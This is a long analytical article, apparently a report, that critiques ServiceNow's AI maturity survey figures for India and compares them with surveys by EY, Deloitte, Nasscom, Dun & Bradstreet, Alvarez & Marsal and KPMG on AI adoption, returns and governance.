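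In India, 54% of organisations deploy AI agents, but only 11% have autonomous workflows. ServiceNow interprets this gap as "clear caution about where AI should be allowed to act independently". In support, it reports that 60% of Indian leaders cited concerns about transparency and the potential for misinformation, 55% about regulatory and compliance complexity, and 50% about data privacy and security.

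The same gap appears in other countries, and in most of them it is larger relative to agent use. The last column below is based on the assumption that every organisation with autonomous workflows also uses agents.

| Place | Use AI agents | Have autonomous workflows | Autonomous workflows as a share of agent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 54% | 11% | 20% |
| Singapore | 51% | 10% | 20% |
| Germany | 58% | 11% | 19% |
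| World | 59% | 9% | 15% |
| Britain | 63% | 6% | 10% |

India's share in the last column is above average and about twice Britain's, but ServiceNow does not attribute Britain's low share to caution. Adam Spearing, who leads ServiceNow's AI innovation work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, says that much of the investment so far has been exploratory and that many companies are only now about to move their pilots into live use (Willing, 2026, *ServiceNow On Why U.K. AI Maturity Lags Soaring Spend*). For Germany, where the percentages are almost the same as India's, ServiceNow blames structural deficits in data, governance and old systems. Ramzipoor gives a similar explanation for the world as a whole, saying that agents can do useful work inside one department's data but cannot coordinate across several.

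The Indian release supports this explanation as much as the one based on caution. More leaders cited data (74%) than cited any one of the three concerns, and 56% cited difficulty integrating legacy systems. Even if managers trust an agent, it cannot handle a purchase from start to finish without access to the warehouse's stock records.

Lack of time is another plausible explanation. In Singapore, the share of enterprises using agents rose from 22% to 51% in one year. If Indian adoption was similarly fast, more than half of the companies with agents may have had them for less than a year, which is little time to redesign a whole business process. Many companies may also see no need for such a redesign. Ramzipoor reports that only 20% of organisations worldwide expect to have autonomous workflows in two years. The other 80% may be cautious, pessimistic about their data, or content with assistants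 that help people work faster.

The Press Trust of India offered another explanation, that a lack of good governance is already holding back companies. If so, countries with more testing and auditing should tend to have more autonomous workflows, but the few published figures show no such pattern. Singapore has 28% on the testing item and 10% with autonomous workflows, while Germany has 16% and 11%. These figures cover too few countries, with overlapping margins of error, to rule the idea out. Within each country, the companies that test may still be the ones that automate.

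The leaders' concerns may be real but not the reason for the low figure. ServiceNow lists them as considerations and challenges, and its release doesn't link a leader's concerns to what that leader's company has automated. Leaders in other countries share these concerns. In Australia, 62% cited transparency and misinformation and 54% cited data privacy and security, while in Singapore 58% cited privacy and security. ThoughtLab could test the caution explanation by checking whether the Indian companies with the most worried leaders are also the ones that use agents but stop short of autonomy, or by asking leaders why they stopped there.

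Why Indian companies keep people involved in each step affects how serious the shortage of testing is. If they do so deliberately, those people are a check on the AI, and the lack of formal processes is less dangerous than it appears from the 22% figure. If they do so only because poor data and old software prevent further automation, they could remove the human checks as soon as their systems improve, whether or not anyone has started testing the AI.

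## The maturity score and the claim that governance brings higher returns

In its Indian release, ServiceNow gives India a governance score of 55 out of 100, against 78 for Pacesetters in the Asia-Pacific region, the companies that do best on its index. It reports that those Pacesetters earn a 149% return on their AI. The release implies that Indian companies would earn more if they governed AI better. Whether the numbers support this depends on how ServiceNow turns survey answers into scores and picks its Pacesetters.

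### How the index turns answers into a score

The fullest account of the method is in the 2025 white paper. ServiceNow and Oxford Economics wrote questions for five pillars: strategy and leadership, workflow integration, talent and workforce, AI governance, and realising value from AI investment. They then scored each organisation on each pillar using principal component analysis. This method finds which answers tend to rise and fall together across organisations and combines them into one number, giving the most weight to the answers that follow the common pattern most closely. They put each pillar score on a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged the five, so governance made up a fifth of the overall score.

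The white paper calls this an "objective representation" of the data. The arithmetic is objective, but people chose the questions, and the white paper describes the equal weights as the researchers' view. The method also doesn't measure how important a practice is. If companies with few AI policies were just as likely to hire outside auditors as companies with many, auditing would get little weight in the governance score, even if it prevented a lot of harm.

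Comparing scores across years is even harder. In its standard form, principal component analysis measures each organisation against the average of its own sample, so the raw scores average zero every year. The published average then depends on how the researchers convert raw scores to the 0–100 scale. Suppose they set 0 at the lowest raw score, −3, and 100 at the highest, 5. The average organisation, at zero, gets 37.5. If the best organisation reaches 6 the next year and the others stay where they are, the average organisation's score drops to about 33 even though the organisation hasn't changed. The white paper defines 0 as no maturity and 100 as full maturity, which suggests fixed end points, but it does not explain how the researchers set them.

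For 2026, ServiceNow added pillars for data modernisation and for management and culture. If all seven pillars are weighted equally, governance would count for a seventh of the total. The 2026 releases mention only "a proprietary indexing model". ServiceNow's *The state of enterprise AI maturity* used the same phrase for the previous edition, so the phrase doesn't show whether ThoughtLab kept the old method. The releases and web pages do not give the full list of questions, their weights or the conversion to the 0–100 scale.

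### Why the average went from 44 to 35 to 51

The worldwide average maturity score fell by nine points in 2025 and rose by 16 in 2026. The table compares these averages with the scores of Pacesetters. The 2024 and 2025 averages for other organisations are calculated from the other figures in the table.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research firm | Oxford Economics | Oxford Economics | ThoughtLab |
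| Pillars | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Average score | 44 | 35 | 51 |
| Pacesetters' share of the sample | about one-sixth | 18.2% | about 21% |
| Pacesetters' average | 54 | 44 | 74 |
| Other organisations' average | 42 | 33 | 45 |
| Highest score | 71 | 57.9 | not given |

ServiceNow attributes the 2025 fall to the speed of the technology, citing the view of its chief digital information officer, Kellie Romack, that AI is evolving faster than humans can adapt. On its page of 2025 results, it also blames a shortage of AI skills, worries about data security and a lack of cohesive strategies. Lichtenberg quotes ServiceNow's Diana David as saying at a Fortune conference that AI was everywhere that year but had not yet shown up in company value.

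If companies had really slipped that far, their answers to repeated questions should show it. Many questions appear in similar words in the 2025 white paper and in ServiceNow's *Impact AI* (2024), the white paper for the first edition. Both mostly give the answers for Pacesetters and other organisations separately. Combining the two groups gives these approximate shares for the whole sample:

| Practice | 2024 | 2025 |
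|---|---|---|
| Significant progress assessing AI applications and data requirements | 48% | 52% |
| Significant progress on data governance, security and AI-specific policies | 45% | 46% |
| Significant progress formalising data governance and privacy compliance | 47% | 44% |
| Significant progress connecting separate stores of data | 44% | 44% |
| Strongly agree that they have defined measures of AI's impact | 34% | 29% |
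| Strongly agree that they have the right mix of skills | 35% | 33% |
| Have training programmes for AI skills | 57% | 59% |
| Have invented new workflows that combine people and AI | 19% | 14% |

These eight shares fell by about one percentage point on average, while the index fell by a fifth. Most of the shares count only the most positive answers, so they could fail to reflect a shift from mild agreement to disagreement, and the index also includes other questions. But companies were doing roughly the same things in both years. New questions, harder questions or a different scale probably explain much of the index's drop. Oxford Economics worked on both editions, so the change of research firm cannot explain it.

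A falling score might still be reasonable if the standard had risen. A company that used AI well in early 2024 could seem behind a year later because it had no AI agents. In that case, a lower score wouldn't mean that the company's use of AI had got worse.

The rise in 2026 is even harder to take at face value. In 2025 the highest score among 4,473 organisations was 57.9. A year later about a fifth of the sample scored above 60, and Pacesetters averaged 16 points above the previous year's best. The gap between Pacesetters and the rest grew to 29 points, from 11 or 12 in both earlier editions. Yet the share of organisations that had integrated AI across business functions almost halved in the same year.

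Struble attributes the rebound to the start of an "execution phase", with clearer direction and more accountability. Some of the improvement may be real, because AI agents became much more useful over the year. But Struble also writes that the definition of AI maturity changed from adopting AI in 2024 to carrying out plans in 2026. Brian Solis, ServiceNow's head of global innovation, wrote before the 2026 results came out that the research team was updating its methodology. If the definition and the method both changed, the scores of 35 and 51 are not on the same scale.

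The national scores also moved together. Singapore's score went from 45 to 34 to 53, according to ServiceNow. Between 2025 and 2026, Germany's rose by 18 points and Australia's by 15. Either a large worldwide rise in competence or a change in the scoring scale could produce this pattern. ThoughtLab could distinguish between the two by scoring both years' answers with one formula, using only the questions and countries common to both surveys.

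The research firm IDC runs a similar benchmark, and its average score rose only from 2.39 to 2.43. IDC's *Ambition Is Everywhere, Maturity Is Rare* (2026) covers 1,900 organisations in 20 markets and sorts them into five stages, from ad hoc to optimised. If IDC numbers the stages from 1 to 5, the increase equals one point on a 100-point scale. IDC also changed its benchmark in 2026, making governance a separate dimension, so revising a measure does not necessarily make scores jump. The share of organisations at the top stage rose from 0.4% to 3.1%, but 61.3% were still in the two lowest stages.

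The two firms use different samples and questions, so IDC's result does not prove that ServiceNow's is wrong. But a 16-point rise in AI maturity across the world's large organisations should also show up in data from other sources. According to Lichtenberg, ServiceNow plans to add agentic AI to the measure next year, which will probably cause another break in the series, and David could not rule out another dip in scores.

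### India's 55 against the Pacesetters' 78

Indian respondents as a whole scored 55, while Pacesetters in the Asia-Pacific region, which ServiceNow says are about 23% of organisations there, scored 78. Kulmeet Bawa, who heads ServiceNow in India, describes this difference as a gap between India and "the world's AI leaders". Any country would look weak in this comparison unless its average company scored about as high as the region's best.

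Part of the gap also comes from the way ServiceNow defines Pacesetters. They are the organisations that scored above 60 on an index that includes governance, so a high governance score helps an organisation qualify. Suppose governance scores in the region follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, and all seven pillars count equally and vary equally. The top 23% of a bell curve average 1.32 standard deviations above the mean. If all the pillars rose and fell together, Pacesetters would score about 26 points above the regional average on governance (1.32 × 20). If the pillars were unrelated to one another, Pacesetters would still score about 10 points above it (26 ÷ √7).

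The real pillars are probably quite closely linked. In its 2024 white paper, ServiceNow reported that clear leadership and strategy were strongly correlated with better governance, more integrated workflows and a more skilled workforce. An ordinary country in the region might therefore show a gap of about 23 points. Worldwide, Pacesetters average 74 on the whole index, which is also 23 points above the average of 51 for all organisations.

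Indian companies are probably on both sides of the comparison, too. In the 2024 edition, 23% of Indian organisations were Pacesetters, second only to the United States with 28%. In 2025 India came first with 31%, nine points ahead of the United States. About 158 of the roughly 814 Pacesetters worldwide that year were Indian, or nearly one in five, although Indian companies made up only 11% of the sample. If Indian companies did moderately well in 2026, some of them contributed to the score of 78.

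ServiceNow doesn't give India's average score in the 2024 or 2025 white paper, or the country's overall score in the 2026 Indian release. The best published guide to India's earlier standing is its share of Pacesetters, which was among the highest. In the 2025 white paper, Indian and Australian respondents were also the most likely to strongly agree that they had dealt with data governance and security and written AI-specific policies. All of these results rely on leaders' own accounts.

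A fairer comparison would be between India's average governance score and the regional or worldwide average. ServiceNow doesn't publish either average in these releases, but Struble's figures give a range for the worldwide one. The highest-scoring pillar worldwide was vision and leadership at 57, and the lowest was AI-enabled workflows at 40, so governance must be between the two. India's score of 55 is therefore at most two points below the worldwide average and could be as many as 15 points above it. The testing and auditing figures, 22% in India and 20% worldwide, also don't suggest a large deficit.

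Comparing Indian Pacesetters with Pacesetters elsewhere would show whether the country's best companies govern AI as well as their peers. ThoughtLab would have to compare Indian companies with foreign ones of similar size in the same industries to find out whether location itself matters.

In the scores that ServiceNow has released, India got 41 for AI-enabled workflows, 14 points lower than for governance. IDC also found that governance had advanced furthest of its four dimensions worldwide and that technology was the least mature. Both results cast doubt on the idea that companies have neglected governance most, though neither shows that Indian governance is good enough for the risks.

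### What a return of 149% means

Return on investment is normally the gain minus the cost, divided by the cost. At 149%, a company that spends 100 rupees on AI gets 249 rupees of benefit. ServiceNow gives figures for three groups of Pacesetters:

| Pacesetters in | Return now | Projected return | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 149% | 181% | within two years |
| Europe and the Middle East | 164% | 199% | within two years |
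| World | 160% | 194% | "next year" or "in two years" |

The worldwide projection is for "next year" on ServiceNow's page of worldwide results, but Struble, on another ServiceNow page, gives two years. It is also unclear whose forecast this is. ServiceNow writes "we project" on the worldwide page, but according to the German release, the companies themselves expect the increase.

ServiceNow does not explain in its 2026 releases or web pages how managers calculated their returns, and the result can depend heavily on which costs they included and how they valued the benefits. Say a bank pays 100 rupees for AI software and values the staff time it saves at 249 rupees. The return is 149%. If the bank also counts 100 rupees for cleaning up data and training staff, the return drops to 24.5%. If the saved time leads to neither lower payroll nor more business, there may be no financial gain.

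The return also depends on which year's spending is counted. If a company's AI spending grew at the worldwide rate, it rose from 100 to 210 in a year. A 160% return requires benefits of 260 on the earlier spending and 546 on the later spending. Systems bought a few months ago have rarely had time to pay for themselves, so managers may have compared this year's benefits with last year's costs, or estimated benefits that had not yet arrived.

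ServiceNow's 2024 survey found much lower returns. Roughly 65% of respondents reported a positive return across business areas, 27% broke even and 7% lost money. Only 23% reported a return above 15%, and only about a third of Pacesetters had reached 15% in any business area. The average of 160% two years later may reflect better AI, a different question or a few very large answers. ServiceNow warned in 2024 that actual results could be quite different from what managers reported, because companies measured them inconsistently. A year later, only 49% of Pacesetters strongly agreed that they had defined measures of the return on AI.

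Other surveys suggest that firm evidence of returns is rare. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) found that 95% of organisations had an AI strategy and 64% reported meaningful business value, but only 8% reported an established return on investment. The next edition, KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), calls the gap between faster adoption and the ability to demonstrate a return the defining signal of the quarter. KPMG's 8% and ServiceNow's 21% come from different samples, but they raise the possibility that many Pacesetters were estimating their returns.

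To support the claim that good governance brings higher returns, ServiceNow also needs a figure for companies with poor governance. Its releases give a return of 149% for Asia-Pacific Pacesetters but no average for organisations outside the Pacesetter group, so readers can't tell how much lower, if at all, the other organisations' returns are.

ServiceNow does compare productivity in the releases, where it writes that Asia-Pacific Pacesetters are "six times more productive than their peers". This more likely refers to the share of companies reporting a productivity gain than to output per employee, since it is hard to believe that a Pacesetter's employee does in a day what an employee elsewhere does in six. In the 2025 edition, ServiceNow credited Pacesetters with 1.9 times the "increased efficiency/productivity" of others. The white paper shows that 57% of Pacesetters and 30% of others had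 achieved their targets for it, which is a ratio of 1.9. If ServiceNow calculated the 2026 figure in the same way, the share of Pacesetters reporting a gain in productivity was six times that of other companies, but the gain itself could be small.

### Whether governance causes the returns

Good governance could raise returns. The lender from the first section, for example, had a loan model that would have refused 300 of 1,500 women who went on to repay. If testing exposed the problem and the data scientists cut the refusal rate for these women to the men's 8%, the lender would gain 180 good borrowers. Testing can also stop a company from spending heavily on a system that doesn't work. But auditors cost money and approvals take time, so governance could also lower returns, at least at first. The survey would need to show which effect is larger.

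ServiceNow can't show that governance brings higher returns by comparing Pacesetters with everyone else, because "value creation" is one of the seven pillars of the maturity score. If that pillar includes questions about returns, as the matching section of the 2024 survey did, ServiceNow has partly selected Pacesetters for their high returns, so those returns are little evidence of what governance does.

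Pacesetters also differ from other organisations in almost everything else the survey covers:

| Practice | Pacesetters | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Build trust and transparency into AI processes from the outset | 69% | 16% |
| Provide tailored, ongoing AI training | 57% | 4% |
| Attract, hire and retain AI talent | 68% | 10% |
| Integrate and optimise data before using AI at scale | 64% | 14% |
| Use agents in autonomous, multistep workflows | 36% | 2% |

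The gap on trust and transparency is 53 points, the same as the gap on training and slightly smaller than the gap on talent. One could use the same survey to argue that training or hiring brings higher returns. David did roughly that at the Fortune conference, where he named investment in talent as the biggest gap between leaders and the rest. In its German release, by contrast, ServiceNow puts the Pacesetters' results under a heading that translates as "The AI lead begins with governance".

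Even if governance and returns were clearly linked, the returns could be leading to the governance. A company whose first AI project makes a large profit has the money to hire auditors and a strong reason to protect what it has built, while one whose pilots all failed has little AI left to govern. A single survey can't show which came first, but ThoughtLab could survey the same companies again and check whether those that introduced testing in one year earned more in the next.

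Good management could also produce both strong governance and high returns. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 40 are well run. Of those 40, 30 have strong AI governance, compared with 10 of the other 60. Half of the well-run companies and a tenth of the others earn high returns on AI, whether or not their governance is strong. Among the 40 companies with strong governance, 16 earn high returns, or 40%. Among the 60 without it, 10 do, or about 17%. The companies with strong governance are more than twice as likely to earn high returns, but only because more of them are well run.

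ServiceNow's earlier findings make this explanation quite plausible. In 2024, strong leadership and strategy predicted a high overall score better than any other factor. Industry may play a similar role. In 2025, 32% of technology companies were Pacesetters, compared with 14% of insurers. Technology companies have many advantages in using AI besides governance.

Optimistic answers may also explain part of the link. The same manager reports both how well the company governs AI and how much it earns from AI. Managers who tend to describe everything favourably will give higher answers to both questions, which creates a correlation even if governance and returns are unrelated. IDC's benchmark suggests that such optimism is common. IDC asked organisations to describe their own approach to AI and then scored them by its own method. Only about one in six of the self-described "thrivers" reached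 the top two stages.

The 2025 white paper contains a more elaborate version of the claim. ServiceNow modelled what would happen if every company on the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, reached Pacesetter level, and found that their combined gross margins (sales minus the direct cost of what they sell) could rise by $113 billion, or about $56 million per company. It attributed 36% of this gain to leadership, 30% to governance and 23% to spending. But it calculated these shares by "isolating the correlation" between each pillar and the financial gains. Reverse causation and good management would affect the shares just as they affect the simpler comparison, so the roughly $34 billion credited to governance is not an estimate of what better governance would earn.

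### The SAS and IDC study

The software company SAS makes a stronger claim in a report with research by IDC. According to Geekzone's *AI market continues to mature in APAC, SAS report shows* (2026), organisations that invested in trustworthy AI were 15 times more likely to report a strong or high return on their AI projects. Of the organisations with the best governance, data quality and auditability, 62% reported such a return, compared with 4% of the "laggards". Unlike ServiceNow's releases, the SAS report at least includes a comparison group.

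The ratio of 15 is so large partly because it compares the two ends of the range. Geekzone describes the leading group as comparatively small and gives no figure for companies in the middle. If 30% of the middle companies reported strong returns, and trustworthy practices were the whole cause of the difference, an average company that joined the leaders would roughly double its chances of strong returns.

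That assumption faces the same objections as ServiceNow's claim. Companies with profitable AI can afford better data and more audits, and capable managers may deliver both good governance and good returns. SAS also counts data quality among the trustworthy practices. Accurate data makes almost any AI system work better, so it could account for much of the difference even if auditing contributed nothing. The outcome is also self-reported.

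The study's results for Oceania help test the claim because they cover two years. The region's trustworthiness index rose by 3.3 points to 59.5, with improvement on all five dimensions, while the index of AI's impact fell by 13 points. If better governance quickly produced better returns, both should have risen. The benefits may take longer than a year to appear, or something else may have pushed impact down. SAS points to a lack of local infrastructure and concludes that better governance alone will not bring further gains. It also attributes the higher impact score of 2025 to early optimism about what AI would deliver. If that is right, self-reported returns can be very inaccurate, which makes the figures of 62% and 4% less reliable too.

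A study that followed the same companies for several years, measured governance before returns, and took returns from audited accounts would be much better evidence. An experiment inside one company could be better still. A bank with 40 AI projects of similar size could choose 20 at random for independent testing before launch, leave the others under its usual checks, and compare costs, losses and income a year later. It should exclude projects that could seriously harm customers, since those need testing whether or not it pays.

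## What other surveys of Indian executives found

Consulting firms, software and data suppliers and a trade association also surveyed Indian managers about AI in 2025 and 2026. Some asked about policies, audits and risk checks in much more detail than ServiceNow did. The share of companies with some form of AI governance ranged from 8% to 75%, depending on the question.

### AI use and spending

Deloitte's figures are the most favorable to India. In its *State of AI in the Enterprise* survey for 2026, 40% of Indian respondents reported significant or full use of AI, compared with 28% worldwide, according to CIO&Leader's *Indian companies lead global peers in AI adoption*. The article does not give the number of Indian respondents. If there were 200, the margin of error would be about seven points, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a 12-point lead.

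The 40% may be an average across departments, since 62% reported using AI at scale in product development alone. Only 0% to 4% of Indian organisations reported a high level of AI expertise, a range that presumably covers several kinds of AI. Companies can use a lot of AI without much expertise if they buy it ready-made. Of the Indian respondents, 31% relied on off-the-shelf tools and another 49% both bought and built AI tools.

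EY, another accounting and consulting firm, announced its survey results on 16 November 2025 with the Confederation of Indian Industry, a business association. The full report, *Is India ready for Agentic AI?* (EY, 2025), covers over 200 leaders of Indian enterprises. It found that 47% of companies had several live uses of generative AI, 10% were expanding it across the business, and the remaining 44% or so were still running pilots or trials.

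In an earlier survey, from March and April 2025, EY (2025) reported that no Indian organisation in the sample was still at pilots or proofs of concept, and that 30% had fully integrated AI across the enterprise. Indian companies are unlikely to have gone back to pilots over the summer. Part of the gap is probably because EY seems to have asked about AI in general in the spring, including older systems such as fraud detection, while the later survey covered generative AI and agents. The rest may be because EY surveyed different companies.

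In EY's November report, 24% of companies had AI agents in active use, less than half of ServiceNow's 54%. EY asked managers to pick the one description that best fitted their company's AI, and about 46% picked workflow automation. A company that mostly automates workflows but also runs a few agents would count toward ServiceNow's 54% but not EY's 24%.

The two firms' budget figures are harder to reconcile. Over 95% of the companies in EY's sample gave AI less than a fifth of their IT budget, with roughly equal numbers at 0–5%, 5–10% and 10–20%. Taking the middle of each band, and 25% for the few companies above a fifth, gives an average of about 9%, compared with ServiceNow's average of 16.6% for India. Even if every company were at the top of its band, and the top 4% spent their entire IT budget on AI, EY's average would be only about 15%.

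A difference in who answered, or in what they counted as AI spending, explains the gap between EY's 9% and ServiceNow's higher share more simply than rapid growth does. EY's figure could be read as support for ServiceNow's growth rate, since total growth of 119% would imply a share of about 8% a year earlier. But EY published only about half a year before ThoughtLab finished its survey, and the Creative Strategies panel still averaged roughly 9% in May 2026.

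### Dun & Bradstreet's two reports

Dun & Bradstreet, an American supplier of business data, published Indian results from two rounds of the same quarterly survey in August and November 2026. Dun & Bradstreet (2026) labels the August results "Q3 findings". Free Press Journal's *69% Of Indian Businesses Plan To Increase AI Spending* (2026), from 2 November, gives no quarter, but the company released results for Taiwan two days later, and 張's *鄧白氏：台灣企業AI動能指數Q4達57* (2026) assigns those to the fourth quarter and compares them with the third. The worldwide share of companies with fully AI-ready data also rose from 6% in a July release by Dun & Bradstreet (2026) to 8% in the November story.

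| Indian businesses that | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have AI projects under way | 100% | not given |
| Are still planning or piloting | 44% | under 40% |
| Are scaling AI into production | 30% | 35% |
| Use AI in several core processes | 19% | 26% |
| Plan to spend more on AI | 69% | 69% |
| Report some measurable return | 73% | not given |
| Have data fully ready for AI | 4% | 3% |
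| Have data mostly ready | 30% | 42% |
| Have data partially ready | 58% | 44% |

Neither publication gives the size of the Indian sample. The AI survey covers 10,000 businesses in 32 countries, an average of about 312 per country, and Dun & Bradstreet's *India Financial and Investment Confidence Indices Report Q3 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of 300 businesses in India. If the AI survey's Indian sample is about the same size, the drop from 4% to 3% represents about three companies, too few to indicate a real change. At that sample size, the rise from 30% to 42% in "mostly ready" data is larger than chance should produce, since the margin of error for the difference is about 7.6 points. But few companies can put their data in order in three months. More likely, different companies answered, or managers interpret "mostly ready" inconsistently.

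Dun & Bradstreet must have surveyed mainly companies with some interest in AI, because most Indian businesses are tiny and 100% of a random sample could hardly have had AI projects. For 44% of the companies surveyed, a project "under way" meant one being planned or piloted.

The 73% with measurable returns also needs careful reading. It combines 50% with returns in specific pockets of the business and 23% with broad or strong returns (28% worldwide). Managers seem to interpret "measurable" loosely. In May, Dun & Bradstreet (2026) put the worldwide share with at least some measurable return at 60%, but the same release lists 67% with early signs or pockets of return, 20% with several projects delivering a return and 10% with strong returns, a total of 97%.

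According to the November story, businesses with fully ready data were 6.3 times more likely to report broad or strong returns than those with partially ready data. If this ratio comes from the Indian answers, the group with fully ready data may contain only about nine companies. Good management could also produce both ready data and high returns. The same problem weakens ServiceNow's claim about governance.

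Dun & Bradstreet's 69% and Deloitte's 94% are shares of companies that plan to spend more, so neither can confirm a growth rate. In August, 56% of Dun & Bradstreet's Indian businesses expected a moderate increase, 13% a significant one and 31% no change. For these companies' AI spending to rise by an average of 81%, as ServiceNow's respondents worldwide expected for next year, the growth would have to be very uneven. If "moderate" means 30%, the 13% would have to increase their spending by nearly 500%.

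The surveys also disagree on how India compares with the world. Deloitte puts Indian companies well ahead in using AI, while ServiceNow puts them slightly behind in using agents. In Dun & Bradstreet's November results they are about level, with just over 60% past the planning stage, compared with 張's figure of 64% for the world.

### Surveys that ask about governance

EY's report has a chapter on governance, but the chapter gives no figures on what Indian companies do. It argues that companies should move from "trust us" to "show us" by keeping records of data sources and decisions, tracking versions of each model, monitoring for bias and falling accuracy, and having outsiders validate the results. EY has a stake in this, because it is piloting "Fairness Passports" with the government's IndiaAI Mission. These are files of evidence on where a system's data came from and how it performed in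 bias tests. The closest survey result is that 64.5% of leaders rated data governance and security a very severe challenge in scaling generative AI, which shows that they are concerned but not what governance their companies have in place.

In Deloitte's closest result, security and compliance controls were the top investment priority, named by 68% of Indian respondents. This result has a similar problem, because a company with no controls could give the same answer as one expanding good controls.

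Nasscom, the trade association of India's software and IT services companies, asked more directly about responsible AI in a survey of 574 senior executives in October and November 2025, according to the news agency ANI. Free Press Journal's *60% Of Indian Firms Confident In Scaling AI Have Mature Frameworks* (2026) reports that all of them came from companies involved in developing or using AI commercially. The Tribune's *30% Indian businesses have responsible AI practices* reports that 30% had mature practices for responsible AI and another 45% were putting formal frameworks in place. The share with mature practices was 46% among large companies, 20% among small and medium-sized ones and 16% among start-ups.

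The 60% in the Free Press Journal's headline is the share with mature practices among companies that feel confident about scaling AI responsibly. Nasscom found mature practices in 30% of all the companies it surveyed, so reading the 60% as a share of all companies would double the actual result. Together, the two figures imply that no more than about half of the sample feels that confident.

Large companies strongly influence the overall figure of 30%. Unless Nasscom weighted the answers, large companies must make up between 38% and 47% of the sample for the three groups to average 30%. If they made up 10%, and the rest were split evenly between smaller companies and start-ups, the overall share would be about 21%.

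Companies appear to have rated their own maturity. Nasscom's *The State of Responsible AI in India 2023* says large companies reported higher maturity than smaller ones, and ANI describes the 30% for 2025 as businesses that report mature practices. In the 2023 edition, 60% of businesses were mature or had taken steps towards responsible AI, according to Computer Weekly's *India firms warm to responsible AI*. The nearest equivalent for 2025 is 75%. Companies may have improved, the answer options may have changed, or managers may have learned which answer is expected.

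Alvarez & Marsal's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025) has the most detailed questions and apparently the smallest sample. The American consulting firm spent a month surveying heads of technology, security and risk in India, 74% of them at firms with more than 1,000 employees. The report's percentages suggest that only about 27 people answered, since 18.5% is five out of 27, 66.6% is 18 out of 27, and nearly all the others also fit, allowing for some loose rounding.

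Of these companies, 60% had basic AI governance policies, but only 19% had done structured risk assessments covering legal, ethical and social effects. Two-thirds either did no formal audits or relied on ad hoc checks, and 15% had a plan for responding to AI incidents. If the sample was 27 companies, the 19% represents five of them and has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

KPMG's *Generative AI Survey Report 2025* (2025), a survey of 62 board members, found a similar pattern. Of their companies, 53% had a responsible-use policy and 24% did regular AI audits. These boards were probably not Indian. KPMG's Indian firm published the report in December 2025 and writes of "Indian organisations", but it credits the survey to KPMG in the United States, and one answer option mentions regulation "in the US and internationally". The report also contains careless errors. An appendix table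 on risks repeats the percentages from the table on adoption, so it shows only 3% worrying about data privacy, while the main text gives a much higher figure. KPMG's results are useful for comparing answers to different questions, but they should carry almost no weight as evidence about India.

### How the question changes the share of governed companies

The table sorts the results by what managers had to confirm. It includes Salesforce's *89% of India's Tech Leaders Prioritise Data Modernisation for AI Success* (2025), which is about rules for data in general, though it is easy to mistake for a result on AI governance.

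| What the question was about | What companies reported | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written policy | Basic AI governance policies | 60% | Alvarez & Marsal |
| | A responsible-use policy | 53% | KPMG (possibly US boards) |
| | Formal frameworks and policies for data | 52% | Salesforce |
| A responsible person or committee | An AI ethics board | 8% | KPMG (possibly US boards) |
| A working test or audit | A mandatory security review before launch | 56% | Alvarez & Marsal |
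| | Audits that are more than ad hoc | about 34% | Alvarez & Marsal, calculated |
| | Simulated attacks on AI systems | under 30% | Alvarez & Marsal |
| | Validation by a third party | 27% | KPMG (possibly US boards) |
| | Regular AI audits | 24% | KPMG (possibly US boards) |
| | Testing, auditing and risk assessment | 22% | ServiceNow |
| | Structured risk assessments | 19% | Alvarez & Marsal |
| The company's overall standing | Mature practices, or a formal framework in progress | 75% | Nasscom, in The Tribune |
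| | Mature practices only | 30% | Nasscom, in The Tribune |

The same company can count as governed in some of these surveys and ungoverned in others. The lender with the loan-scoring model, for example, might have a two-page AI policy, a chief risk officer responsible for AI, and a security team that reviews every new system before launch. Nobody has tested the model on different groups of borrowers or audited its decisions. This lender would have the policy that 60% of companies in Alvarez & Marsal's survey reported and the security review that 56% reported. Its managers could tell Nasscom that they are putting a formal framework in place, which would make it part of the 75%. But it would have no ethics board or regular audits, and it should answer no to ServiceNow's question.

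Fewer companies report audits than policies. This is unsurprising, because a company can write a policy in a week and keep it for years without further work, whereas an audit takes staff, money and access to records, and the company has to repeat it.

Small differences in wording also matter. Alvarez & Marsal's 60% is for companies with "basic" policies, and elsewhere its report describes the same 60% as having "some policy/roles", which might include a company that has appointed someone but written nothing down. The 19% counts only companies whose risk assessments are structured and cover legal, ethical and social effects. A bank that carefully assesses only how much money a model could lose would not be counted. If the firm had asked about "basic" risk assessments and "comprehensive" policies, the gap between the two figures would probably have been much smaller.

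The 56% with mandatory security reviews is the exception among the checks. Companies can put an AI tool through the review they already use for other software, so some of those outside ServiceNow's 22% probably review their AI tools for security. A security review can reveal that outsiders could steal the lender's data, but not that the model refuses too many women. The reviews may also miss AI-specific security problems, since only 26% of Alvarez & Marsal's companies had controls against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads.

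There is little evidence on how many companies have a person or committee responsible for AI. KPMG's 8% figure is for ethics boards, and it is not certain that those boards are Indian. Even if they are, the figure is a poor guide to how many companies have someone in charge, because an ethics board is an elaborate arrangement and the lender's chief risk officer, for example, could do the job without one.

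Like other news reports, *India's Enterprise AI Investment Jumps 119%, Governance Measures Lag Behind* (Jha, 2026) applies ServiceNow's 22% more broadly than the survey did, to "proper AI governance systems". A reader who then saw Nasscom's 30% for "mature" practices could easily conclude that the surveys disagree or that governance has worsened since 2025.

### What agreement among the surveys is worth

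The similar figures for risk assessments (19%), ServiceNow's combined item (22%) and audits (24%) are weaker evidence than they seem that about a fifth of companies check their AI properly. The questions differ, one sample may be American and another has about 27 people in it. Even if the figures matched more closely, the surveys could all be wrong in the same way.

When surveys share the same biases, adding more of them makes the result look more certain without making it more accurate. Suppose that 10% of all Indian companies using AI test and audit it, but 20% of the large ones do. Suppose also that survey firms mostly question large companies, and that one in 20 managers whose company does no testing answers yes anyway. Each survey will then find about 24% (20% plus a twentieth of the remaining 80%). Five such survey results would agree closely, and all would overstate the true share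 by about 14 points. The surveys may also overlap, because India has a limited number of technology chiefs at large companies and several firms may be questioning the same ones.

Most of the sponsors also have something to sell:

| Survey | Who answered in India | Date | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, in CIO&Leader | Number not given | 2026 edition | Auditing and consulting |
| EY | Over 200 enterprise leaders | Published November 2025 | Auditing and consulting |
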